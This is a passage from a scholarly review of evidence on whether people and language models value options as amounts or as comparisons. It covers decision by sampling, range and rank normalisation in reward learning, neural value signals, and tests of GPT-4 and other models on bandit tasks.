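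## Whether people choose by amounts of value or by comparisons

Some economists only want to predict choices, but psychologists and neuroscientists want to know how people make them. They therefore care whether the brain works out an amount of value for each option or only compares the options with one another.

In *Does the brain calculate value?*, Vlaev, Chater and colleagues (2011) arrange theories of choice along a spectrum. At one end are theories in which the brain computes the value of each option separately and picks the highest, such as expected utility theory and prospect theory. In the middle are theories in which the brain computes values that depend on what else is available. In regret theory, for example, a gamble is worth less to someone who expects to regret passing up the alternative. At the other end are theories in which the brain only makes comparisons, like a pan balance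 that tips towards the heavier of two objects without giving the weight of either.

Value-first theories predict that if a woman prefers a banana to a sandwich, also offering her an apple should not make her prefer the sandwich, because neither value depends on the apple. *Decision by Sampling* (Stewart, 2009) describes an experiment by Wedell that contradicts this. People chose between an 83 per cent chance of $12 and a 30 per cent chance of $33. When Wedell added a 78 per cent chance of $10, which has a slightly lower probability and prize than the first gamble, they favoured the first. When Wedell instead added a 25 per cent chance of $30, which is slightly worse than the second gamble, they favoured the second.

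The list of possible answers can also shift a valuation. Researchers asked people which sure sum was worth as much as a 50 per cent chance of £200. The most popular answer was £60 when the list ran from £40 to £70, and £100 when it ran from £90 to £120. Results like these count against value-first theories, but they don't show which of the other two kinds is right, since context matters in both. Consistent choices would not rule out comparison-only theories because, as Vlaev and colleagues note, someone who always compares things with the same background will choose as consistently as someone with fixed values.

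### How decision by sampling works

Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed a comparison-only theory called decision by sampling in 2006. It is a form of rank encoding, which means valuing an outcome by its position among other outcomes seen or remembered. They started from the finding that people are good at telling which of two tones is louder but poor at saying how loud either one is. In the theory, a person values a sum of money in three steps:

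1. She brings to mind a few other sums, some from the choice in front of her and some from long-term memory.
2. She compares the target sum with each of them, noting only whether it is larger.
3. The share of these comparisons that the target wins is its value to her.

Suppose the target is £5, and £1, £2, £3, £10 and £20 come to mind. The target is larger than three of the five, so its value is 0.6. If the remembered sums are £2, £6, £8, £10 and £20, it is larger than only one, so its value is 0.2. Replacing the £20 with £2,000 would change neither value, because the size of the differences between the sums doesn't count.

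On this theory people don't store a utility curve in memory, but we can still plot the values of many sums to see what curve they form. For example, someone's memory might hold mostly small sums: £2, £3, £5, £8, £15, £25, £40, £90, £200 and £600.

| Target | Remembered sums it beats | Value |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| £50 | 7 | 0.7 |
| £100 | 8 | 0.8 |
| £500 | 9 | 0.9 |

Going from £10 to £50 adds 0.3 to the value, going from £50 to £100 adds 0.1, and going from £100 to £500 adds another 0.1. Economists associate this concave curve with diminishing marginal utility, but here the slope at any sum depends on how many remembered sums lie close to it, not on how useful extra money is. The curve therefore flattens wherever larger sums are rarer than smaller ones.

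To see whether real experience is skewed in this way, Stewart and his co-authors used about 320,000 payments into current accounts at a large UK bank as a rough stand-in for the gains people remember. Small payments far outnumbered large ones. The resulting value curve was close to the sum of money raised to the power 0.47. Other researchers had estimated powers between 0.43 and 0.54, for example by asking people how much money would make them twice as happy. Payments out of the accounts included even more small sums, so the curve was steeper for losses than for gains, as in prospect theory.

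The match is poor for large sums. Above about £10,000 the curve is almost flat, which would make nearly all houses equally valuable. Stewart replies that someone thinking about a house recalls other large sums, not the price of a coffee. That is plausible, but the theory then also needs an account of what comes to mind before it can make firm predictions.

To choose between two gambles, a person repeats the comparisons on randomly picked sums and probabilities, giving a gamble one point whenever one of its features wins. She stops when one gamble is far enough ahead. Points for money and probability are added together, whereas expected utility multiplies utilities by probabilities. Without fitting any parameters to the data, Stewart and Simpson used this procedure to predict the more popular option in all 16 of the choice problems from Kahneman and Tversky's original paper on prospect theory.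 However, the predictions were still right when they replaced the skewed distribution of remembered sums with an even one, so the result is little evidence about memory.

### From counting to a cardinal scale

Decision by sampling takes in comparisons that carry only order and produces numbers between 0 and 1. Kornienko (2013), in *Nature's Measuring Tape*, works out the mathematics of this. Her agent has two abilities, telling which of two things is larger and estimating proportions. The value of an item x, judged against a reference set of n items, is

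v(x) = (number of items smaller than x + λ × number equal to x) / n,

where λ is the chance that the agent judges an equal item to be smaller. One of her reference sets is 10, 11, 12, 12, 18, 18, 18, 18, 19, 20. If λ is ½, an item of size 12 scores (2 + 1)/10 = 0.3, one of size 18 scores (4 + 2)/10 = 0.6, and one of size 20 scores 0.95. The step from 18 to 20 is therefore worth slightly more than the step from 12 to 18, although it is only a third as large.

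The scale is cardinal because differences between scores have a definite meaning, as shares of the reference set. But a new reference set can widen some differences and narrow others, and changing the scale's zero and unit cannot undo this. Kornienko recovers the economists' stable utility function as a special case, in which the agent's memory is so long that the reference set hardly changes. As the reference set grows, each item's score approaches its true rank in the environment. Robson had shown that an agent who uses those ranks as utilities is least likely to pick the smaller of two items by mistake.

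One of Kornienko's results shows a weakness of judging by rank. If λ is ½, the average score of the items in any reference set is exactly ½, because two items drawn at random from the same set are equally likely to win. She imagines Robinson Crusoe choosing between two coconut trees, each of which drops one coconut a day at random. If he can remember only one tree's coconuts at a time, he is indifferent between a tree of small coconuts and a tree of large ones. He prefers the tree with large coconuts only if he can remember both trees' coconuts together.

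Crusoe's apparent attitude to risk also depends on the tree. If the coconuts on one tree weigh 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 ounces, their average is 6. A certain 6-ounce coconut beats four of the five and scores 0.8, while a random one scores 0.5 on average, so he takes the certain one. If the coconuts on a second tree weigh 1, 17, 18, 19 and 20 ounces, their average is 15. A certain 15-ounce coconut beats only one of them and scores 0.2, so he takes the random one. An observer would call him cautious at the first tree and reckless at the second, though he uses the same rule at both.

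### Shop prices and salaries

*Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) describes an experiment in which Ungemach, Stewart and Reimers tested decision by sampling on shoppers leaving a supermarket. Each shopper chose between a 55 per cent chance of 50p and a 15 per cent chance of £1.50. The researchers used the till receipt as a record of the prices the shopper had just seen. The more of those prices fell between 50p and £1.50, the more likely the shopper was to choose the £1.50 gamble. This fits the theory, since £1.50 is more than each of those prices and 50p is not. But the shoppers chose what to buy, and people who buy many items at around £1 may differ from other people in how they view gambles.

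In another of their studies, the researchers chose the prices themselves. Participants all faced the same choice of gambles, but some first saw prices of 74p and £1.07, while others saw 19p and £3.80. If we pool the two prizes with the two prices, £1.50 ranks three places above 50p in the first group and only one place above it in the second. The two groups did choose differently. Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin, in *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*, object that the range of the sums changed along with the ranks. The gap between the prizes covers the whole range of the pooled sums in the first group, but only 28 per cent of it in the second. Range normalisation, which values an outcome by where it lies between the lowest and highest outcomes of its context, would therefore also make £1.50 look better in the first group.

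Data on pay suggest that both rank and range matter. Brown and colleagues studied employees at a sample of UK companies and found that, after controlling for salary, satisfaction with pay depended on how the employee's salary ranked within the company and where it lay between the company's lowest and highest salaries.

### Are feelings more ordinal than reasoning?

People might use amounts for some judgements and comparisons for others. Pham, Faraji-Rad and colleagues (2015) propose in *Affect as an ordinal system of utility assessment* that judgements based on feeling are closer to rankings, while deliberate judgements are closer to ratings. They suggest that feelings evolved to guide choices such as fight or flight, which require only ranking the options, but they have no direct evidence that feelings evolved this way.

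Their first three studies compared ranking with rating. Of the 231 participants who considered a set of faces, 60 per cent would rather rank them for attractiveness and rate them for intelligence, and 28 per cent preferred the reverse. The majorities were smaller for dishes and gadgets. In the second study, another 92 people both ranked and rated faces. Ranking seemed the better fit to 59.5 per cent of those judging attractiveness and 36.4 per cent of those judging intelligence. In the third, 99 students judged pictures of pastries, some of them in a room that smelled of baking. The smell made students who ranked the pastries more confident in their answers, but not those who rated them.

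The fourth study is more informative because nobody asked the participants to rank anything. The researchers analysed the answers of 130 students, who scored photographs of 12 people from 0 to 100, either as possible dates or as partners for a class project. Students judging dates were less inclined to follow the order of the photographs on the screen. They also remembered better where their three favourites had been and in which order they had placed their second, third and fourth choices. They seem to have made more comparisons, but someone can compare photographs and still have an amount of liking for each.

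The last two studies tried to show that ranking explains known quirks in how people feel. In one, 815 people first judged sets of pictures, then said how much they would pay for a bundle of either five or ten DVDs. Among those who judged the pictures silently, without ranking or rating them, the average price rose from $24 for five DVDs to $37 for ten after judgements of qualities such as attractiveness, and from $25 to $59 after judgements of qualities such as intelligence. Ranking the pictures first also made people less sensitive to the number of DVDs than rating them did. In the other study, 1,309 people imagined winning $25 in a lottery whose other prize was either $15 or $50. The other prize affected their excitement more if they had just ranked pictures than if they had rated them.

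Pham and colleagues' argument that ranking explains the effect of feeling relies on how the two effects combined, which accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in answers in each study. A buyer with only a ranking would also know that ten DVDs are better than five, but not that they are worth $13 more. Pham and colleagues claim only that feeling is more ordinal than reasoning, and the six studies give that claim fair support.

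### A direct test of the effect of rank

Decision by sampling makes the bolder prediction that changing the sums a person has recently seen should change her choices even when the range stays the same. Stewart and Reimers had reported evidence for this. They gave one group gambles with prizes of £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500, and another group gambles with prizes of £10, £310, £410, £460, £490 and £500. The utility curves they fitted to the two groups' choices differed as the theory predicts.

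Later work undermined this kind of evidence. Stewart's own research group found that choices do not reliably reveal the parameters of several such models, and withdrew its conclusion that a similar study from 2015 supported the theory. André and de Langhe also pointed out that the groups in some of these experiments answered different questions, so their answers could differ even if they valued money in the same way. When researchers reanalysed only the gambles that both groups had seen, they found either no effect or results that went against the theory. Those reanalyses could have missed a real effect, however, because participants may not have seen enough other sums before reaching the shared gambles.

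Forsgren and colleagues designed their experiment to meet all these objections, and registered their predictions and analyses in advance. They recruited just over 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They analysed the answers of 728, after excluding those whose reported experience on the site did not match their group. Each participant made 60 training choices, typically between options such as a 60 per cent chance of $4.00 and a 77 per cent chance of $3.20. One group saw mostly low sums and the other mostly high sums, with the same probabilities and almost the same range. Everyone then made the same six test choices and said how strongly they preferred the option they picked. The researchers compared the groups' average answers directly instead of fitting curves to them.

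A simulation of decision by sampling predicted that the group trained on low sums would choose the riskier option more often. But that group chose it 45.2 per cent of the time, and the other group 44.2 per cent. Average strength of preference, on a scale from 0 (clear preference for the safer option) to 100 (clear preference for the riskier one), was 43.4 in the low-sums group and 42.6 in the other. Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are with and without an effect, were 0.082 for choices and 0.079 for strength of preference, so the data were about 12 times as probable if training made no difference.

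The experiment detected a different effect of context. Half the participants saw the options described as gambles, and the other half saw them described as online jobs with some chance that the client would refuse to pay. Among people new to the site, the job description raised the share of riskier choices from under 30 per cent to about 60 per cent, although the sums and probabilities were the same. These newcomers may have believed that careful work would improve their chance of payment.

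The result covers one kind of task, and Forsgren and colleagues call for independent laboratories to repeat it. They did not record the order of the six test choices, so they could not check whether there was an effect on only the first. They also report that Frydman and Jin obtained results consistent with decision by sampling in an experiment that separated rank from range. A defender of the theory could also argue that people draw mainly on long-term memory, which 60 choices barely alter, but this would mean giving up the theory's most easily tested prediction. There is strong evidence that context changes choices, but the evidence that it does so through rank is now weak.

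Noguchi and Stewart's 2018 version of the theory is also less strictly ordinal than the original, because the chance that one sum beats another depends on the percentage difference between them. A sum with a 10 per cent advantage wins half the time, and one with a 20 per cent advantage wins almost always. Each win still earns one point, however large the difference, but the revision moves the theory away from the comparison-only end of the spectrum, where Vlaev and colleagues had placed it.

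### Does the brain store values?

Neuroscientists have looked for amounts of value in the brain. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, summarise the evidence for them, although they don't accept the usual conclusion from it. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, and in some connected areas reflects how much people value money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. When people traded money against the sight of attractive faces, activity in part of this region tracked the rate at which they exchanged one for the other. We would expect this if the brain converted different goods into a common currency.

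Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept these correlations but doubt that the signals are values. Tremblay and Schultz recorded from neurons in monkeys that were offered pairs of rewards, and found that the neurons responded more strongly to a reward when it was the better of the pair than when the same reward was the worse. One explanation is that neurons adjust their limited range of firing rates to the values on offer. Hayden and Niv think it simpler to suppose that the neurons signal the outcome of a comparison. If so, the signal comes after the comparison and can't be the amount that the brain compares. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found responses that were more stable from one pair to another, but Hayden and Niv judge that most findings point the other way.

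A signal can also rise with value without measuring it. Hayden and Niv give the example of a swarm of bees choosing a new home. Potential sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, but each scout checks only three or four, and not very accurately. Scouts that like a site recruit others, and the swarm chooses the site that attracts enough support. Recruiting rises with the quality of the site, although no bee has worked out that quality. In the brain, attention and the vigour of movement also rise with value, and some neurons may simply identify which reward is on offer. If an experiment uses only three or four rewards, some of those neurons will happen to fire most for the best one.

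Hayden and Niv propose testing whether neurons represent value by presenting two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together for the first time. If neurons represent value, the pair should produce the same activity as a familiar single offer of 0.10 ml. The test is fair even if extra juice has diminishing value, because the total is the same in both cases. When they wrote, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried it. Passing the test would not be enough to establish a common currency, because that would also have to cover goods other than juice.

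Their alternative is that the brain often learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, without learning what each action is worth. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that strengthens whichever action turns out better than expected may end up always taking the third, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. Those weights don't show that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first. But the learner still needs an expected amount of reward to tell whether an outcome was better than expected, so the proposal removes stored values for each option but still relies on amounts. Experiments in which people learn values by trial and error bear on this proposal more directly than recordings made during familiar choices.

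### Choosing without a common currency

Walasek and Brown argue that many everyday choices involve no overall scale of value. They say we compare options only with respect to a "covering value", such as research ability. They imagine a university choosing between two candidates. The first has an h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work, of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The second has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The first candidate wins if only research matters, and the second wins if only teaching does. If both matter, the committee must weigh 22 points of h-index against 3 points of teaching, and Walasek and Brown deny that there is a common scale for doing so.

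They do allow trade-offs within a single covering value. If being outgoing and being conscientious both make someone a better teacher, a large advantage in one can make up for a small disadvantage in the other. But the same traits may have quite different weights for research, so a model with one fixed set of weights will fail whenever the covering value changes. On this view, a person who reverses her preference need not be irrational, because she may be judging by a different covering value. For example, she might choose a sorbet when she is thirsty and a bag of fries later, when she is hungry.

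Walasek and Brown admit that it is hard to prove that a common currency of value does not exist, so they rest their case on how many puzzling findings its absence would explain. Some of this support is weaker than it looks. For example, they predict that adding a third smartphone to a choice between two will stop affecting people's preferences once an experimenter tells them to judge by battery life. A theory with a common currency makes the same prediction, because people could still convert everything to that currency while giving battery life all the weight. A better test would be to raise the first candidate's h-index from 62 to 63 and see whether an undecided committee then prefers that candidate, which is the same test as the one for the graduate who could not choose between law and the violin.

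Walasek and Brown conclude that without a common currency, people must rely on ranks and simple rules. One such rule works like the health-first ranking, but it moves on to the next feature whenever the options are close on the first, not only when they tie. This avoids trade-offs, but a slightly better researcher could beat a far better teacher. Adding up each candidate's ranks avoids that result, but it treats one place in the research ranking as worth exactly one place in the teaching ranking, which is itself a rate of exchange. Committees do make such appointments, and if their decisions were consistent across many candidates, an economist could work out the rate they were using. Walasek and Brown expect the decisions to be inconsistent, because Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining several rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

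## What people and language models store when they learn from rewards

Researchers cannot know everything that shaped how people value familiar goods or printed gambles. Experiments on learning largely avoid this problem by starting with options that participants know nothing about, such as abstract symbols that earn points. Participants find out by trial and error which options are worth choosing. The experimenter controls every reward they see and can then test whether they stored how much each option is worth or only how the options compare.

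### How an estimate moves

Most models of this kind of learning share one rule. The learner keeps an estimate Q of what each option yields. After an outcome worth r, the estimate moves by a fraction of the gap between the outcome and the expectation:

new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q)

The fraction α, called the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. If a player expects 50 points from a slot machine, receives 70 and has a learning rate of 0.2, her estimate rises by a fifth of the 20-point gap, to 54. If the machine's payoffs vary around a fixed average, her estimate settles near that average. She usually picks the machine with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks another, especially when the estimates are close.

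The rule works with any number for r. If r is the payoff in points, the learner learns each option's average payoff, which is an amount. If r is 1 when an option's payoff is higher than the rival option's and 0 when it is lower, she learns how often the option beats that rival, which requires only comparisons. Researchers therefore want to know which r people use.

### Learning in groups, choosing across them

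In the learning phase of the standard design, options appear only in fixed groups. In the transfer test that follows, participants choose between options from different groups, usually without seeing the payoffs.

Touchard and Hayes (2025), in *Can Visual Fixations Explain Context-Dependent Reinforcement Learning?*, taught 50 students about eight symbols in four pairs, with average rewards of 15 and 18 points, 21 and 24, 27 and 30, and 33 and 36. Each pair appeared 30 times, and after every choice the students saw how many points each symbol earned. In the transfer test, a student who had stored amounts would choose the 21-point symbol over the 18-point one, but a student who had stored only each symbol's rank within its pair would choose the 18-point symbol, because it was the better of its pair and the 21-point symbol was the worse of its pair.

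In choices like this, where amount and position conflict, the students chose the higher payoff only 39 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the original pairs. But they still remembered something about the amounts. When both symbols had been the better of their pairs, or both the worse, the students were right 63 per cent of the time, although they would have had to guess if they had known only the positions. Models that combined amounts with positions best fit the choices of 80 per cent of the students.

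The effect can occur even when the payoffs differ much more. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018), 60 people learned about symbols presented in pairs. One symbol had a 75 per cent chance of paying 10 cents and was the better of its pair. Another had a 25 per cent chance of paying €1 and was the worse of its pair. The first was worth 7.5 cents on average and the second 25 cents. In the transfer test, people chose the first on 71 per cent of the occasions when it appeared and the second on 41 per cent.

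### Four ways to code a payoff

To say that people store "relative" value leaves open what the value is relative to. Suppose three symbols in a group pay 10, 12 and 50 points. A learner could enter the payoff itself into the update rule, or one of three codes that depend on the group:

- Range normalisation subtracts the lowest payoff and divides by the distance from lowest to highest.
- Rank encoding gives the share of the other payoffs that this one beats.
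- Divisive normalisation divides the payoff by the sum of all the payoffs in the group.

| Payoff | Range | Rank | Divisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

Range normalisation keeps the relative spacing of payoffs within a group, so it is not purely ordinal. The step from 12 to 50 is 19 times the step from 10 to 12, both in points and in the range column, whereas rank encoding makes the two steps equal. Range normalisation changes only the zero and the unit, which are arbitrary on a cardinal scale. But it loses the information needed to compare payoffs across groups, because each group gets its own zero and unit, as Alice's and Bob's utilities did. Divisive normalisation also preserves the ratios between payoffs within a group, but it lowers every value when the group grows. If a fourth symbol paying 40 joins the group, the value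 of 50 falls from 0.69 to 0.45 under the divisive code and stays at 1 under the other two.

When a learner sees only two payoffs at a time and judges each by that pair alone, scoring by range and scoring by rank give the same result. The better payoff scores 1 and the worse scores 0, however far apart they are. Touchard and Hayes used such pairs, so their results show that a payoff's position in its pair matters, but they cannot show whether people also store how far apart the payoffs are.

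### Rank or range?

In *Testing models of context-dependent outcome encoding in reinforcement learning*, Hayes and Wedell (2023) ran two experiments with real rewards, using tasks for which the codes predict different choices. Their rank model applies the idea behind decision by sampling to learning: an outcome's value depends on its rank in a sample of recent outcomes from the same group. They also tested a mixture of range and rank. According to *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*, both ideas come from Allen Parducci's 1965 range-frequency theory, and decision by sampling keeps only the rank part. The models that included rank fitted Hayes and Wedell's data best, which shows that rank matters but does not rule out an effect of range.

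Hayes and Wedell have also found that people sometimes prefer an option with a lower average payoff if it gives the better outcome most of the time. A made-up example shows why this suggests that people judge payoffs by rank. One machine always pays 20. The other pays 22 on 80 per cent of trials and 2 on the rest, an average of 18. If the learner judges each payoff by its position in the full range from 2 to 22, the steady machine scores 0.9 and the variable one averages 0.8, so she prefers the steady one. If she ranks each payoff among all those she has seen from both machines, counting ties as half a win, the steady machine scores 0.35 and the variable one averages 0.65, so she prefers the variable one even though it pays two points less per trial on average.

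The evidence for range normalisation comes mainly from Bavard and Palminteri (2023), *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*. They tested divisive normalisation, which was the dominant theory because it works well for perception, in eight experiments with 500 participants in total. In the first, people learned about four groups of symbols, with average payoffs of 14 and 50; 14, 32 and 50; 14 and 86; and 14, 50 and 86.

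If people used the divisive code, they would value an 86-point symbol less after learning about it in a group of three than in a pair. Instead, they chose the one from the group of three slightly more often. They also chose a 50-point symbol more often if it had been the best of its group than if it had been the middle one. This fits the range code. Amounts still had some effect, since people chose the 86-point symbols somewhat more often than the 50-point symbols that had been the best of their groups.

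One reviewer of *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* objected that nearly all the testable predictions of divisive normalisation concern choices among three or more options, while the transfer test offered only two at a time. The objection would weaken a claim about how people compare options when they choose. But Bavard and Palminteri were testing how people code payoffs while learning, and in that phase they did vary the number of options offered together.

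These results conflict less with Hayes and Wedell's than the theories' names suggest. The payoffs in each group are equally spaced (14, 32 and 50 in one, 14, 50 and 86 in the other), so the middle payoff scores 0.5 by both range and rank. The experiments therefore count against the divisive code without favouring range over rank. A better test would teach people one group paying 10, 12 and 50 and another paying 10, 48 and 50, then offer them the two middle symbols. People using a pure rank code would be indifferent, while people using a range code would clearly prefer the symbol paying 48.

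People chose the middle symbols almost as rarely as the lowest, which neither code predicts. To fit this, Bavard and Palminteri raised the range score to a power, which averaged 2.97 across participants. A middle payoff then scores about 0.13 instead of 0.5. In two further experiments, they made the best symbol unavailable on many trials, so people had to choose between the other two. The middle symbol's value then rose to roughly what the range code gives without the exponent. The low value of the middle symbols therefore seems to depend on how often people chose them as well as on their payoffs.

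### Reaching a goal

In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins explain the same pattern without rescaling. They propose that people find it rewarding to reach a goal, which in these tasks is to pick the best option available. They imagine someone who orders chocolate ice cream, her favourite of the two flavours she thinks are on sale, and then discovers that the cart also has pistachio, which she likes more. The chocolate is as good as before, but she has not reached her goal of getting the best flavour available.

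In their model, the r in the update rule is

r = w × (goal signal) + (1 − w) × (payoff)

where the goal signal is 1 if the option gave the best outcome and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight on the goal. The signal sorts outcomes into just two ordered categories, which makes it coarser than a rank. In one large dataset w averaged 0.56. If we apply this weight to payoffs of 14, 50 and 86 and score the payoffs out of 100, the three symbols are worth 0.06, 0.22 and 0.94. The middle one is much closer to the lowest, as Bavard and Palminteri found.

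That dataset came from an earlier experiment by Bavard's group with 800 participants. In its hardest test, people chose between a 25 per cent chance of 10 points, which had been the worse option in its original pair, and a 75 per cent chance of 1 point, which had been the better option in its pair. People chose the first only 42 per cent of the time, although it is worth more than three times as much on average. The goal model best described about 34 per cent of participants, and range normalisation best described 19 per cent. Most of the rest fitted other models, including one in which people repeat a choice after a win and switch after a loss. Molinaro and Collins then ran a preregistered experiment to separate the two theories. The goal model also did better in that experiment and in a second sample.

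Their model also helps to explain why results differ between tasks. The weight on the goal was higher when people learned about one pair at a time than when they learned about several pairs at once (0.59 against 0.52). It was also higher when they saw the payoffs of both options than when they saw only the payoff of the one they chose (0.60 against 0.53). Both conditions make it easier to tell which option is best. People who learn more successfully within each group of options may therefore do worse when options from different groups are combined.

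### Repeating past choices

The better option in a group is also the one people choose most often, so a preference for it in the transfer test could be partly habit. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, propose that people store ordinary average payoffs and, separately, a tendency to repeat past choices. Each time a group appears, the chosen option's repetition bias moves a fraction of the way towards 1, and the biases of the others move towards 0. Payoffs affect these biases only by influencing what the person chooses. The chance of choosing an option depends on the sum of its estimated average payoff and its bias.

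In the first of their nine new tasks, people learned about two pairs of options. The options in one pair typically gave a reward 70 and 50 per cent of the time, and those in the other 70 and 20 per cent. The better options in the two pairs were equally good, but the one in the second pair was easier to spot, so people chose it more often during learning. When people first had to choose between these two options, 73 per cent took the one from the easier pair. Theories of relative value also predict this, because its advantage over the other option in its pair was larger.

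Wagner and colleagues then showed a new group of 49 people the harder pair 50 times and the easier pair only 30 times. This time 29 per cent took the best option from the easier pair. Relative value still favours that option, so the reversal is strong evidence for an effect of repetition. The design was imperfect because the worse option in the easier pair now paid off 40 per cent of the time instead of 20, and people had more opportunities to learn about the harder pair. However, the learning model's estimates for the two best options, excluding the repetition bias, did not differ by the end.

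Wagner and colleagues also reanalysed six older datasets, including two of Bavard and Palminteri's. Their model fitted best in 13 of the 15 datasets, a version of the goal model in one, and a model of relative value in the other. None of the competing models used rank, so we can't tell from this comparison whether repetition could also account for Hayes and Wedell's results.

Two findings fit poorly with the repetition account. First, when Bavard and Palminteri made the best symbol unavailable on some trials, people chose the middle one more and came to value it more, which looks like an effect of repetition. Yet Wagner and colleagues' model fitted those data better when they left these trials out of the repetition bias. Second, Wagner and colleagues' participants gave higher payoff estimates for options they had chosen more often, even when the payoffs were equal, whereas a habit could change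 people's choices without changing their beliefs about payoffs. Bavard and Palminteri's participants also rated each symbol's payoff from 0 to 100, and those ratings almost perfectly matched the pattern of their choices in the transfer test. Either repeated choice changes the stored value, or people work out what an option is worth partly from how often they chose it.

Bays and Dowding found that after a standard learning task, people remembered the highest and lowest rewards more accurately than those in between. They had seen the high rewards far more often, so repetition alone does not explain this pattern. A learner who codes payoffs by range needs to know the highest and lowest values.

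### Is the update rule right?

All these theories use the same update rule but differ in what goes into it or what people add to it. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, tested the rule itself. In their task, 862 people chose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs, between 1 and 100 points, drifted over time. The best conventional model correctly predicted 60.6 per cent of the choices of people it had not been fitted to, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Eckstein and colleagues then replaced its equations with neural networks that could learn any update from the same inputs. This raised the figure only to 60.8 per cent, so a more flexible formula for updating a single estimate hardly improves the predictions.

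Predictions improved to 65.4 per cent when an outcome's value could depend on the estimates for the other options, and to 68.3 per cent when the model also had a richer memory of past rewards. The second result matched that of a general-purpose network with far fewer constraints. The richer-memory model uses an S-shaped curve to convert the latest payoff into an option's new value, without using the option's old value. Recent and distant rewards change how steep the curve is, so the same 60 points can have quite different values after a run of good payoffs and after a run of bad ones.

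This supports the general finding that people do not store plain averages, but it does not distinguish between rank and range. The task had no transfer test, and its payoffs drifted, which gave people a reason to rely on recent outcomes that they would not have had with fixed payoffs.

### Language models in the same tasks

Researchers can give a language model the same tasks in words, with slot machines in place of symbols and a list of past payoffs in the prompt. The model's parameters do not change during the task, so any learning comes from how it uses the list. In *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral on five tasks adapted from human experiments. One prompt listed only the payoffs, and the other also stated how the payoffs in each round compared. They ran each combination of task, model and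 prompt 30 times, for 1,200 runs in all.

The table shows how often the models chose an option that had usually done better in its own group when the transfer test paired it with one that had usually done worse in its group. An agent that always maximised its average payoff would also sometimes make this choice, so only a rate above that agent's is a sign of bias.

| Task | Payoff maximiser | Plain list | With comparisons |
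|---|---|---|---|
| Large and small gains and losses | 62.5% | 64.3% | 77.6% |
| Two pairs paying 0 or 1 point | 75.0% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| Four pairs, averaging $15 to $36 | 62.5% | 72.1% | 92.6% |
| Groups of two and three | 96.9% | 81.1% | 93.6% |
| Pairs that test whether frequent wins outweigh a higher average | 50.0% | 57.7% | 72.1% |

The bias was statistically clear in two tasks with the plain list and in four with the comparisons. It could not show up in the fourth task, where position and amount never conflicted. The third task used the same averages as Touchard and Hayes's experiment. With the comparisons in the prompt, three of the four models chose the $18 machine much more often than the $33 one. In the fifth task, the models also tended to choose machines that won most of the time over machines that paid more on average, as people do.

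Adding comparisons raised the models' accuracy within groups from 74.6 to 81.5 per cent in the learning phase, but lowered their accuracy across groups from 77.1 to 73.4 per cent in the transfer test. GPT-4 was the most accurate model overall but had the strongest bias. In a shorter version of the third task, it chose the $21 machine over the $18 one only once in 57 attempts.

Hayes and colleagues also examined a smaller model, Gemma 7B, which had not been trained to chat or follow instructions. They tested whether the activity of each of the 3,072 units in its last hidden layer varied with differences in amount or in relative value. With the plain list, 19 per cent of the units tracked amounts and 3 per cent tracked relative values. With the comparisons, 2 per cent tracked amounts and 72 per cent tracked relative values. So the bias does not require training on human feedback, and the wording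 of the prompt changes which kind of value the model represents.

Habit is a possible explanation here too. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which language-model agents explored too little on similar tasks, partly because they favoured frequent actions, and failed to act on what they already knew. Hayes and colleagues found that a model that stored amounts, but learned more from outcomes that confirmed its earlier choices, reproduced some, but not all, of the bias. However, they did not fit a separate repetition bias like Wagner and colleagues'.

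Hayes and colleagues ran these experiments in March and April 2024 with prompts that told the models to answer without explaining why, so the size of the bias may be quite different in current systems that reason before they answer. People have to remember past payoffs, but these models had every payoff in the prompt and only needed to average the numbers. In an earlier study by Hayes and colleagues, telling the models to estimate each machine's expected payoff before choosing almost eliminated the bias.

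## Evidence that people reason in coarse categories, and what coarseness saves

In Molinaro and Collins's model of learning, people sort outcomes into two classes. Psychologists have found signs of similarly coarse sorting in tasks that don't involve learning from rewards, such as naming tones and choosing between responses to an epidemic. Coarse sorting sometimes leads to worse choices, but it can save a lot of effort.

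### Naming tones and lengths

In an absolute identification experiment, participants learn a number for each tone in a set, from lowest to highest. They then hear the tones one at a time and try to give each its number. In 1952 Pollack found that listeners rarely made mistakes with four tones but often did with five or more.

Researchers measure performance in bits. Someone who identifies two equally likely tones perfectly transmits 1 bit per tone, and each doubling of the number of tones adds another bit. Pollack's listeners levelled off at about 2.5 bits, however many tones he added. Since 2^2.5 is about 5.7, they did roughly as well as someone sorting the tones into six classes without error. The limits for loudness and saltiness are similar, at about 2.3 and 1.9 bits.

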